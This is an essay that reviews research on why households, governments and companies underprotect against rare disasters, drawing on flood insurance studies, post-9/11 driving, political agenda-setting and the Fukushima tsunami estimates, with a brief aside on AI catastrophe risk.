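American disaster aid is usually small. From 2016 to 2023, the average grant from FEMA's main programme for individuals and households was $3,014, while the average flood insurance payout was $57,410, according to the Congressional Research Service. The most a household could get in housing assistance was $34,900. For the owner of the flood house, the average grant would cut the expected loss from $2,000 a year to about $1,970, and a guaranteed maximum grant would cut it to about $1,650. So an owner who understood the aid rules would still have most of her reason to insure.

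People could expect far more aid than they would get, so the grants don't settle whether hopes of aid keep people from buying insurance. Better evidence comes from Kunreuther's survey, in which homeowners' lack of interest in earthquake insurance didn't come from expecting aid. But the survey is about 50 years old, and large federal relief efforts since then may have changed what people expect. In the Dutch experiment, the instructions ruled out compensation and most people offered to pay for insurance. This would also fit the view that hopes of aid normally reduce demand, but the experiment had no group that expected aid, so it can't show how much difference the instruction made.

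### Limited liability

Some homeowners don't stand to lose the full cost of a flood. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and its owner owes the bank $270,000. If a flood does $200,000 of damage, she may be able to stop paying the mortgage and leave the bank with the damaged house. Ignoring the damage to her credit and the cost of moving, she loses only her $30,000 of equity. At a 1% yearly risk, her expected yearly loss is $300, so it would be sensible for her to refuse a $2,000 policy.

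This explanation, called limited liability, predicts that people with the largest mortgages will be least interested in insurance and those who own their homes outright most interested. If people used only a probability threshold, debt shouldn't matter. The income pattern that the Congressional Budget Office found fits limited liability, because richer owners usually have more to lose, but it fits equally well with poorer owners being unable to afford insurance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes and different amounts of debt where lenders don't require flood insurance.

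Limited liability can't explain why many participants in the study by McClelland and colleagues offered nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, since they couldn't walk away from the loss. It also can't explain why renters go without earthquake cover for their belongings, because they have no house to leave to the bank.

### Not knowing what insurance covers

Claims Journal reports that many people assume their ordinary home policy covers floods and discover after a disaster that it doesn't. They may take the risk seriously and buy flood insurance once someone corrects the mistake. If the probability of a flood is below a homeowner's threshold for concern, the same correction would make no difference, because she doesn't care whether she is covered.

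California is close to a natural test of whether people go without insurance because they don't know they can get it. Since 1985, the state has required insurers to offer earthquake cover with residential policies (Insurance Journal, 2025), so almost every insured homeowner should have had the chance to buy it without looking for a seller. About 85% still have no earthquake cover. Some probably never read the offer, but lack of opportunity can't explain why so few are covered.

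Schwarcz also cites surveys by Risa Palm of Californian homeowners before and after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. The share who said earthquake insurance was unnecessary fell from 34% to 5%. Insurers already had to offer the cover, so the change is more likely to reflect how people saw the danger than what they knew about buying insurance. Even before the earthquake, though, most homeowners surveyed had not called insurance unnecessary, and people who thought it was necessary might still have gone without it because of the price.

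Ignorance can also be hard to separate from a threshold heuristic, because people who dismiss a risk may never learn whether they are insured against it. A homeowner who dismisses floods has no reason to check whether her policy excludes them. If she later says in a survey that she thought she was covered, the researcher will record ignorance as her reason for not buying flood insurance, even though she never checked because she didn't take floods seriously.

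### Mortgage rules

Fewer people in American flood zones would have flood insurance if it were always voluntary. After few people bought it by choice, Congress passed laws in 1973 and 1994 requiring it for buildings in flood zones with loans from federally insured or regulated lenders. RAND describes compliance as considerable, though it varies between regions.

Because some mortgages require flood insurance, it is difficult to infer what people think of the risk from whether they are insured. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 homes in a flood zone have insurance. If 50 of the owners have mortgages that require it and 25 of them comply, only 5 of the other 50 bought it by choice. Voluntary take-up would then be 10%, compared with 30% overall. The actual average of around 30% also includes compulsory purchases, so it overstates how many people would insure on their own.

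The rule may also explain much of the gap between take-up inside and outside the zones. In New York, homeowners' beliefs about probability hardly changed at the zone boundary, although the Congressional Research Service warns that drawing a line on a map may lead people just outside it to think they are safe. Inside the zone with at least a 1% yearly risk, 46% thought they would be flooded more often than once in 100 years, compared with 44% in the zone that FEMA rates at 1 in 500 and 49% in the lowest-risk areas. If people in other cities think similarly, take-up is higher inside the zones mainly because lenders require insurance. Sandy had just flooded many of these New York homes, which may have blurred the differences.

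### What insured households choose

Households with flood insurance often behave as if they give small risks too much weight. Every household in the study by Collier and colleagues lived in an area with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding and had made a claim. Their homes were worth no more than $250,000, the maximum cover available for a building, so all of them could have insured in full.

Each household chose a coverage limit, the most the insurance would pay, and a deductible, the part of any loss the household would pay itself. The deductible could be $500, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. More than 94% chose one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77% insured the full cost of rebuilding.

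These choices are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. When insurance costs more than the expected loss, as it did for nearly all of these households, the theory predicts that people will save money by covering only part of the risk, unless they are extremely risk averse. Collier and colleagues estimated how risk averse the households would have to be to choose as they did, using a standard measure in which higher numbers mean more risk aversion. They got 2.7 from the coverage limits and 139 from the deductibles.

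Hardly anyone is as cautious in general as a value of 139 implies. Someone with $250,000 who faces an even chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $5,000. She would pay up to about $5,140 to avoid the gamble if her value were 2.7, and about $8,800 if it were 139. But the lower value didn't fit the data well either, because it predicted that households would insure 34 percentage points less of their rebuilding costs than they did.

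The predictions improved greatly when Collier and colleagues assumed that people could overweight the chance of a flood. The average error on the coverage limit fell to 2 percentage points, and the model now predicted slightly more insurance than people bought. People seemed to overweight the probability almost twice as much when choosing a deductible as when choosing a coverage limit, so no single set of preferences explained both choices.

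Almost all of these households paid more than their expected loss, which the simple threshold formula does not allow. To explain this, the threshold account has to assume that people overweight a risk once they have noticed it, which would resemble the bimodal response in the laboratory.

### Why buyers can't speak for everyone else

Collier and colleagues studied only homeowners who had insurance, so their study doesn't show that homeowners in general overweight flood risk. Suppose ten neighbours each face a 1% risk. Three treat it as 4% and buy insurance, and seven treat it as zero. A researcher who studies only the three buyers will find that everyone in the sample overweights the risk fourfold.

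No amount of data on buyers would show how other homeowners would choose. A homeowner who never thinks about floods doesn't choose a deductible or a coverage limit, so an insurer has no record of her preferences. Studying 100,000 buyers would only let researchers estimate very precisely how buyers behave.

People who buy insurance also differ from other people in more than their willingness to pay a premium. In *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes*, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020) ran an experiment with 2,111 homeowners on Dutch flood plains. They randomly assigned people either compulsory public insurance or the option of buying private insurance, then let them pay for measures that would reduce flood damage. A substantial share of people bought the optional insurance and also protected the house, although insured people might be expected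 to spend less on protection because the insurer would pay for most of the damage.

Mol and colleagues found that these cautious people were more risk-averse, had more faith in protective measures and trusted the upkeep of the dikes less. They also cite surveys from Germany and the United States in which people with disaster insurance were more likely to have prepared their homes. Buyers therefore seem to be unusually careful people, and their neighbours may see the danger differently, not just disagree about the price.

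The mortgage rule probably required some of the households that Collier and colleagues studied to insure, and lenders' requirements may account for part of their high coverage. If many of these people would otherwise have ignored the risk, it is surprising that so many paid extra for a low deductible. Perhaps having to fill in the form made them think about a flood for the first time.

### How much of the low take-up a threshold explains

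Nobody has measured the share of uninsured homeowners who go without insurance because the probability is below p*, but surveys allow a rough estimate. Suppose 70% of homes in a flood zone are uninsured. If 28% of owners think the risk is too low to worry about, as in New York, and all of them are uninsured, they make up 40% of the uninsured. If instead only 3% of owners use a threshold, the same share as the Dutch participants who ignored a 1% risk but paid at higher ones, they make up about 4% of the uninsured. Adding the people who refused at every probability raises this to about 12%.

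The New York figure could be too low because Sandy had frightened people. It could also be too high, because some people who called the risk too small may have bought insurance anyway or been required to. The Dutch figures probably miss people who would ignore the risk of a flood until someone asked them about it. Neptune's figure of nearly 70% is higher than any of these, but it includes people who have correctly decided that their homes are safe.

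A strict probability threshold therefore probably explains why a minority of the uninsured people in flood zones lack coverage. Price and tight budgets clearly matter too, since fewer people buy insurance when premiums rise, and more buy it in richer communities. Government aid seems less important, and there is too little evidence on limited liability to judge its effect. The largest uncertainty is probably how many people have never considered the risk. They act as if it were zero, as the heuristic predicts, but telling them a larger probability may matter less than getting them to think about floods at all.

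Thresholds may explain more where disasters are rarer. In the Dutch experiment, the share of people who paid nothing for insurance but would pay at some higher probability rose from 3% at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 to about 7% at 1 in 1,000 and 19% at 1 in 10,000. Many homes outside the flood zones face risks in this range. But at 1 in 10,000, fair insurance against $200,000 of damage costs $20 a year, so an owner who decides it isn't worth the trouble of arranging may be making a reasonable choice.

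## How behaviour changes after a disaster

Botzen and colleagues interviewed New Yorkers only after Hurricane Sandy, so they relied on people's own accounts of how the storm had changed their minds. Observing the same places before and after a disaster is a better way to measure the change. The federal flood insurance program's records make this possible because they show how many policies each community held every year.

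### Insurance before and after a flood

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) matched these records with 643 large American floods between 1990 and 2007. The president declared a disaster after each one, which makes a county eligible for federal aid. Floods on this scale aren't rare, since the median county had three in those 18 years. Gallagher counted a community as flooded if the government paid for public repairs or clean-up there.

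Communities that flood often are more likely to lie on rivers and coasts, where more people insure anyway. Gallagher therefore compared each community with itself in the year before a flood, after allowing for whatever changed across its state at the same time. His equation is

ln(take-up_ct) = Σ β_τ W_cτ + α_c + γ_st + ε_ct.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the number of policies per person in community c in year t. W_cτ is 1 if the community flooded τ years earlier and 0 if it didn't, so β_1 is roughly the proportional change in take-up one year after a flood. α_c covers permanent features of the community, such as a riverside location. γ_st covers anything that affected the whole state s that year, such as a recession, and ε_ct is whatever remains unexplained. The comparison is fair if, after allowing for these differences, it is random which communities flood in a given year.

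Take-up showed no trend in the years before a flood. It then rose quickly and declined slowly:

| Communities | Rise in policies per person | How long the rise lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 8% in the year of the flood, 9% a year later | 9 years |
| Not flooded, but in a flooded county | 2% to 3% | 5 years |
| Not flooded, but in the same television market | about 3% | 6 years |

The figures for television markets come from a longer set of records, covering 1980 to 2007.

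The 9% is a relative increase in take-up, not a rise of nine percentage points. If 30 of every 100 homes had insurance before the flood, about 33 would have it a year later and 67 would still have none. We would expect a much larger increase if most uninsured people ignored floods only until one arrived. People whose own homes flooded may have reacted more strongly, though. Gallagher counted a community as flooded even if only one road was damaged, so many homes there would have stayed dry.

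Flood insurance take-up rose by about the same amount whether a flood had caused a little damage or a lot, which suggests that homeowners weren't revising their estimates of the damage a flood would do. This is a slight problem for an explanation based on the availability heuristic, because a ruinous flood should be easier to recall than a minor one. Perhaps any flood bad enough for a disaster declaration is memorable.

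Local television seems to spread the effect. Each American county belongs to a television market with its own local news, and the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. When part of a market flooded, take-up in its dry communities rose by the same amount whether they were near the flood or far away. Once Gallagher accounted for the television market, living near a flood made little difference, except in the closest county. He also found that local stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods in markets that had one, and that take-up in dry communities rose more when the flood covered a larger share of the market.

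People in the same television market may also share employers and relatives, so television probably doesn't explain all of their reaction to a flood elsewhere. They didn't seem to consider whether the flood was evidence about the risk to their own homes, since they reacted no more strongly when it struck the county whose history of flooding was most like their own.

### Why the effect fades

Gallagher found little sign that a flood changed the price of insurance or the danger of another flood, either of which could have changed demand. The government sets premiums for the whole country and doesn't raise them for homes that have flooded. A flood in one year didn't make another more likely the next. New levees could have reduced the danger after a flood, but engineers had completed most of the country's large flood-control projects before 1980.

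Another possibility is that homeowners learned something from the flood. Gallagher tested this with a standard formula for learning from experience. Someone who has seen S floods in t years should estimate the yearly probability as

(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where α and β represent her initial belief, as if she had already seen α floods in α + β years.

One more flood should change a homeowner's estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose she knows of five floods in the past 50 years and, for simplicity, has no initial belief about the risk. She estimates it at 10% a year. Another flood the next year raises her estimate to 6/51, or just under 12%. Ten years without a flood then lower it to 6/61, or just under 10%.

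Now suppose she gives each year only 90% as much weight as the year after it. Even with a long record, she is then relying on about ten years' worth of evidence. If she again starts with an estimate of 10%, a new flood raises it to 19%, and about six quiet years bring it back to 10%. This is much closer to the quick rise and steady decline in take-up.

Gallagher ran similar calculations using the actual history of floods from 1958 to 2007. When he gave every year equal weight, the formula predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. The versions that fitted best gave older floods less weight.

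People may discount old floods because they forget them, or because they moved to the area later and never knew about them. Gallagher calculated that newcomers made up an average of 5.5% of a county's residents each year. A model in which people remembered every flood since their arrival, but knew of none before it, could also match the pattern. Insurance take-up did fall faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which supports this model. But the model also predicts a larger jump in take-up in counties with more newcomers, and that didn't happen. Under either explanation, people relied on recent local experience when they could have looked at a flood map.

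People don't always discount older evidence. Gallagher cites Davis's study of how people responded to news of local cancer cases. The formula with equal weights could explain those responses. In a plain-language summary, Gallagher (2014) points out that the cases all occurred within three years, whereas a record of floods covers decades.

The gradual decline doesn't show whether people use a threshold. People with different thresholds would drop their insurance at different times, but so would people who just compared the premium with a shrinking expected loss.

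*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), a study of 153 counties in Georgia over three decades, also reports that recent floods raise insurance purchases, but that this increase fades quickly. The effect may therefore usually last less than nine years.

### How soon people give up their policies

Gallagher's figures are community totals, so they don't show whether the people who bought insurance after a flood were the ones who later dropped it. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) followed individual one-year federal flood policies from 2001 to 2009. Counting renewals, the median new policy lasted between two and four years.

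| Year bought | New policies | Still held after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% |
| 2003 | 1,186,000 | 77% | 65% | 57% |
| 2005 | 849,000 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% |

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the number of flood insurance policies in force grew by 14.3% in 2006, compared with no more than 4% in other years. But the people who bought insurance in 2006 dropped it slightly sooner than those who had bought it in 2003 or 2005.

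Some people whose policies ended hadn't decided to go without cover. A policy also ends when its owner moves, and the records don't show whether someone who dropped a policy bought another from a different insurer. But moving can't explain all of the policies that ended, because about 16% of Americans move each year, while 27% of the policies bought in 2001 ended within a year. The median American had also lived in the same home for five or six years, longer than the median policy lasted.

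Policies lasted about as long inside the high-risk flood zones as outside them, although lenders are supposed to make sure that borrowers inside the zones stay insured. Buyers' claims seemed to matter more. People who made a small claim in their first year tended to keep their insurance longer than people who made none, perhaps because they felt they were getting something for their premiums. Those who claimed more than 75% of their cover tended to drop their insurance sooner. Many may have moved out of a ruined house, but Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some thought another flood was unlikely so soon after the last.

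Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* is more reassuring. It reports that close to 30% of the policies on single-family homes in 2012 were more than six years old. The two findings are compatible, because people who renew for years make up a larger share of policyholders than of buyers. If ten new people buy insurance every year, and nine keep it for one year while the tenth keeps it for nine, there will be nine short-term and nine long-term policyholders at any time, even though 90% of buyers leave after a year.

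Katrina did even less to make people prepare in other ways. In May 2006, nine months after the hurricane, a survey of 1,100 adults on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts found that 83% had done nothing to strengthen their homes and 60% had no family disaster plan. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose selling insurance policies that last three, five or ten years and stay with the house when its owner sells it. Homeowners would then have to decide to insure only once, when they were most concerned, and would stay insured after their interest faded.

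### Driving instead of flying

Buying more flood insurance after a flood does little harm and helps people who were underinsured. But fear can also lead people to trade a small danger for a larger one. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001 because people drove instead of flying. That was six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

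He calls the danger they were avoiding a "dread risk", meaning an unlikely event that kills many people at once. His argument has three parts. Americans flew less after the attacks, some of those who stayed on the ground drove instead, and the extra driving caused fatal crashes. The drop in flying is clear, since passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier and 12% fewer in December. Nobody recorded how many people took a car instead, so Gigerenzer looked at how far Americans drove. The figures show the change from the same months a year earlier:

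| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The sharpest rise was on rural interstates, which people use for long journeys that could replace a flight. The rise ended within about a year.

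Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by taking the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and adding nine to each, because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before the attacks. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 deaths.

The surplus comes to about 125 crashes a month, only slightly more than the largest departures from the average in the five earlier years, which were typically about 115. One such month could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 12 months were above the baseline and why the surplus disappeared when driving returned to normal. Something else could have made the roads more dangerous that year, and Gigerenzer acknowledges that he couldn't rule out every alternative.

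The extra driving also seems too small to account for all the deaths. Americans drove about two percentage points more than the earlier trend would suggest, and there were roughly 36,000 fatal crashes a year. If each mile was as dangerous as usual, the extra miles would have caused about 720 crashes, or half the surplus. The rest could have come from longer, more tiring trips, or from people driving badly because of stress. Su and colleagues favoured the stress explanation because they found extra deaths only in the Northeast, near New York. They also disputed that Americans had driven more at all, but they tested this with just nine monthly figures.

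Other critics focused on Gigerenzer's first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), which covered only the three months after the attacks and arrived at 353 extra deaths. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, recalculated the toll using the trend in road deaths from 2000 to 2001, and checked which types of road the extra deaths occurred on. A reply with the same title as Gigerenzer's has the subtitle *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* This fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures show that Americans flew less, drove more and died in more crashes, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

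Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon found that new security checks had made flying less convenient, so queues, as well as fear, may have led some people to drive. The figure of 1,595 is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the extra deaths in that year, and fear of flying probably caused some unknown share of them.

Anyone who did drive out of fear chose the more dangerous option. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The drive is about 3,000 miles, so terrorism would have had to make flying about 250 times as dangerous before driving was equally safe. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect this kind of overreaction when people neglect the probability of a fearsome risk. But people who avoided planes may instead have thought carefully about the probability and overestimated it, because nobody knew whether more attacks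 were coming.

Spaniards reacted differently after bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004. They took fewer trains for about two months, but López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found less highway traffic and no increase in fatal road accidents. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spaniards depended less on cars, had better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. The harm that fear causes therefore depends partly on what people can do instead.

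### Disasters and the political agenda

Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect overreactions in politics too, but governments often do very little after a disaster. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it covered changed the main issues under discussion in their area of policy, and that such events could lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups often tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it.

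Birkland measured attention and political activity, which do not guarantee a law. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that they lead to different kinds of politics. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. The damage was easy to see, the public was furious, and Congress ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill cleanup legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were largely invisible, and politicians were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

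The oil spill seems to have led to a law partly because Congress had already been arguing over the legislation for years and could act while people were angry. If lawmakers have to work out a policy from scratch, the public may lose interest before they finish. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also stresses that the effects of focusing events vary over time and between policy areas, so we can't use a few famous cases to estimate how likely the next disaster is to produce a law.

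Fading attention matters less once a law exists. A homeowner has to renew her flood insurance every year, so she loses her protection soon after she stops worrying, but a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it. So a short period of concern can have a lasting effect, good or bad, if it is long enough to get a law passed.

### Alarm that feeds on itself

Public concern can also grow long after the event that started it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007) describes a process it calls an availability cascade, in which talking about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it more.

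People join a public alarm for two reasons. Someone who knows little about a chemical in her drinking water may reasonably take her neighbours' alarm as evidence that it is dangerous. When she repeats the warning, others hear it from one more person, even though she hasn't tested the water. Other people doubt the danger but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Their silence makes the alarm look unanimous, which persuades still more people. Activists, companies and officials can exploit this process by publicising the cases that suit them.

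Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good by getting people to discuss problems they have long ignored. They worry mainly about scares that lead to wasteful or harmful regulation. They discuss Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. To guard against such scares, they recommend insulating civil servants more from public pressure and putting reliable information about risks online.

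These cases were chosen as examples of costly mistakes, so we can't tell from them how often cascades mislead people. Gallagher's television results support part of the theory, since people responded to coverage of floods that told them little about their own risk. But he didn't test whether their concern led to more coverage, as a cascade would require. The rise in take-up was also small and faded within six years, so any cascade was weak.

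The same social pressures could keep people from worrying about a real danger. If most people seem to think a risk is far-fetched, anyone who takes it seriously may stay quiet to avoid ridicule, and others will then hear little to change their minds. A town could keep treating a risk as zero even though many residents privately take it seriously.

### Disasters that have never happened

All of these responses began with something that people could see or remember. People have no examples to recall of a disaster that has never happened, and each quiet year can make it seem less likely. Someone might start with a 5% estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe, as if she had seen one in 20 years (α = 1 and β = 19). After 20 years without one, the formula that Gallagher used gives 1/40, or 2.5%, and the estimate keeps falling until one happens. Lowering the estimate this way would be sensible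 for a stable hazard such as flooding, but it could be badly wrong for a danger that grows as technology improves, because she could learn little about the years ahead from the quiet ones.

Homeowners responded to floods hundreds of miles away, so people might respond to a warning shot even before any AI catastrophe has happened. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself a catastrophe. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 might qualify. But people may react to such an incident whether or not it is good evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and their concern may fade, as it did after floods.

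An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it. Congress passed an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but lawmakers would have to pass any law to prevent extinction beforehand, relying only on estimates and lesser incidents.

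## How governments and companies treat unlikely disasters

Homeowners often ignore the risk of a flood because nothing prompts them to think about it. Governments and large companies pay people to think about disasters and can afford to find out how likely they are, so limited attention and the effort of finding information should be smaller obstacles for them. Even so, some have left themselves exposed to disasters that their own engineers or planners had described years earlier. One reason is that the people who decide whether to pay for protection may lose little if the disaster happens.

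### Why an organisation may discount a risk its staff take seriously

Organisations can sometimes forecast how many people a hazard will kill, though rarely which people. With other hazards, most likely nobody will die, but there is a small chance that many people will. In *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016) argue that organisations usually take more care to prevent the predictable deaths, even when the expected number is the same, and that there is no ethical reason for the difference.

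Part of their explanation is that common statistical methods for estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. They also argue that decision-makers can have rational incentives to act as if an unpredictable risk were less likely than it is. Limited liability can give a company such an incentive, just as it gives some mortgaged homeowners a reason not to insure. Suppose a company runs a factory whose fumes kill about ten people a year, and a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000. Each site causes an expected ten deaths a year. If the company has $1 billion in assets and must pay $10 million for each death, the factory costs it $100 million a year in damages. An accident at the laboratory would lead to claims of $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so the laboratory's expected cost to the company is only $1 million a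 year. The company therefore has a hundred times as much financial reason to clean up the factory as to prevent the laboratory accident.

To an outsider, this company looks like one that would pay for all of the damage but thinks the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, even though nobody there has misjudged the odds or treated them as zero.

Lipsitch and colleagues point out that deaths that are unpredictable for one organisation may be predictable for a whole society. If a country has 1,000 such laboratories, each with a 0.1% chance of an accident per year, it should expect one accident a year on average. If the accidents are independent, the country faces a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of at least one this year, even though each owner can reasonably consider an accident at their own laboratory remote. Lipsitch and colleagues therefore describe the lack of protection as a market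 failure.

Short terms in a job have a similar effect. A manager who expects to move on in three years has a 97% chance of leaving before a disaster with a 1% yearly probability happens. If she postpones a flood wall, the savings appear in her accounts, while most of the risk falls in her successors' time. Elections can give politicians a similar incentive. Bonfiglioli and Gancia built a mathematical model in which voters can't observe policies or know in advance how able a politician is. Incumbents spend too little on costly policies whose benefits come later, because this makes them look more capable and improves their chances of re-election. The model predicts less of this shortsightedness when the future is more uncertain, presumably because voters learn less about a politician from results that depend heavily on luck.

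Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring combined such incentives with the threshold heuristic in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986) to explain why banks had lent so heavily to developing countries before the debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982. In their account, lenders' perceived probability of a crisis falls as years pass without one, until it drops below a threshold and lenders treat it as zero. Competition makes the problem worse, because a bank that charges enough interest to cover the risk loses customers to banks that have forgotten about it. Even a lender who remembers the danger may have to ignore it or give up the business.

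Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons why societies neglect catastrophes too rare for anyone to learn from experience how to prevent them. The first is the unavailability heuristic, by which a disaster that has never happened seems unlikely because nobody can recall an example. The second is mass numbing, in which people become numb to very large numbers of victims, so a disaster that would kill a billion may worry them little more than one that would kill a million. The third is underdeterrence. Courts and voters normally discourage recklessness by punishing it afterwards, which doesn't work if the catastrophe bankrupts the culprit or destroys the courts.

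Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although for most risks the public worries more than experts do. If he is right, scientific advisers may give ministers warnings that few voters take seriously.

### Voters and disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward politicians for preventing disasters. They compared votes for the president's party with federal disaster spending in each county over five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. Relief covered payments such as compensation for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness covered work done in advance, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap between them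 grew:

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures are in 2008 dollars and exclude firefighting grants, which grew after the September 11, 2001 attacks and mostly concerned terrorism. Including the grants would raise the last preparedness figure to $3.55.

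Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. That is roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next cycle, or about $49 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 by adding the benefits in later cycles, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear. The single-cycle figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also warn that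 the estimate is an average, so if the government already funds the most urgent projects, the next one will prevent less damage per dollar.

Voters may fail to reward preparedness spending because they notice a cheque more than a public work, rather than because they treat future disasters as if they would never happen. They rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to recipients such as individuals and small businesses. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as debris removal, won no detectable votes, although the disaster had already happened and nobody could have thought it too unlikely to matter. Almost all preparedness spending goes on public works, and the estimate for preparedness money paid directly to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

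Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters were impatient or overlooked small projects. Voters were no more likely to reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term or that were especially large.

The government's spending doesn't closely follow the pattern of neglect and then alarm. In counties with 1% more disaster damage, relief spending was about 0.07% higher, but preparedness spending was not significantly higher. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that after Hurricane Andrew and the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims. If that is what critics remember, an agency that wants to avoid blame will get better at delivering aid.

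### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

Officials sometimes have an estimate of a disaster's probability and still do too little. Before Hurricane Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the yearly chance of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans at 0.33% (Posner, 2008, *Public policy towards catastrophe*). Over thirty years, that is a nearly 10% chance.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also had a numerical warning before the disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The company had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the plant's oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the plant. The water disabled the backup power supply, cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

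In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters estimated a 20% chance over 30 years of a major tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast. For any particular stretch, including the one off Fukushima, the chance was about 6%, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres there. Staff thought a sea wall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. That July, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before the company built anything. TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

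Two official inquiries reported in 2012. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that the regulator had not ordered the company to act. It also accused TEPCO of delaying by lobbying and proposing further studies, and said a well-run company would have acted before scientists settled every detail. The government's own investigation committee reported that TEPCO managers regarded the 15.7-metre wave as the product of a hypothetical calculation and didn't think it would come.

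The managers doubted the estimate more than they dismissed a 6% chance as small, so that last finding is a weaker example of a threshold heuristic than it sounds. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether their doubt was justified. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019, partly because it did not consider the 2002 estimate reliable enough, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, another court found the estimate credible in 2022 and ordered former executives to pay ¥13 trillion, but a higher court reversed that decision in 2025.

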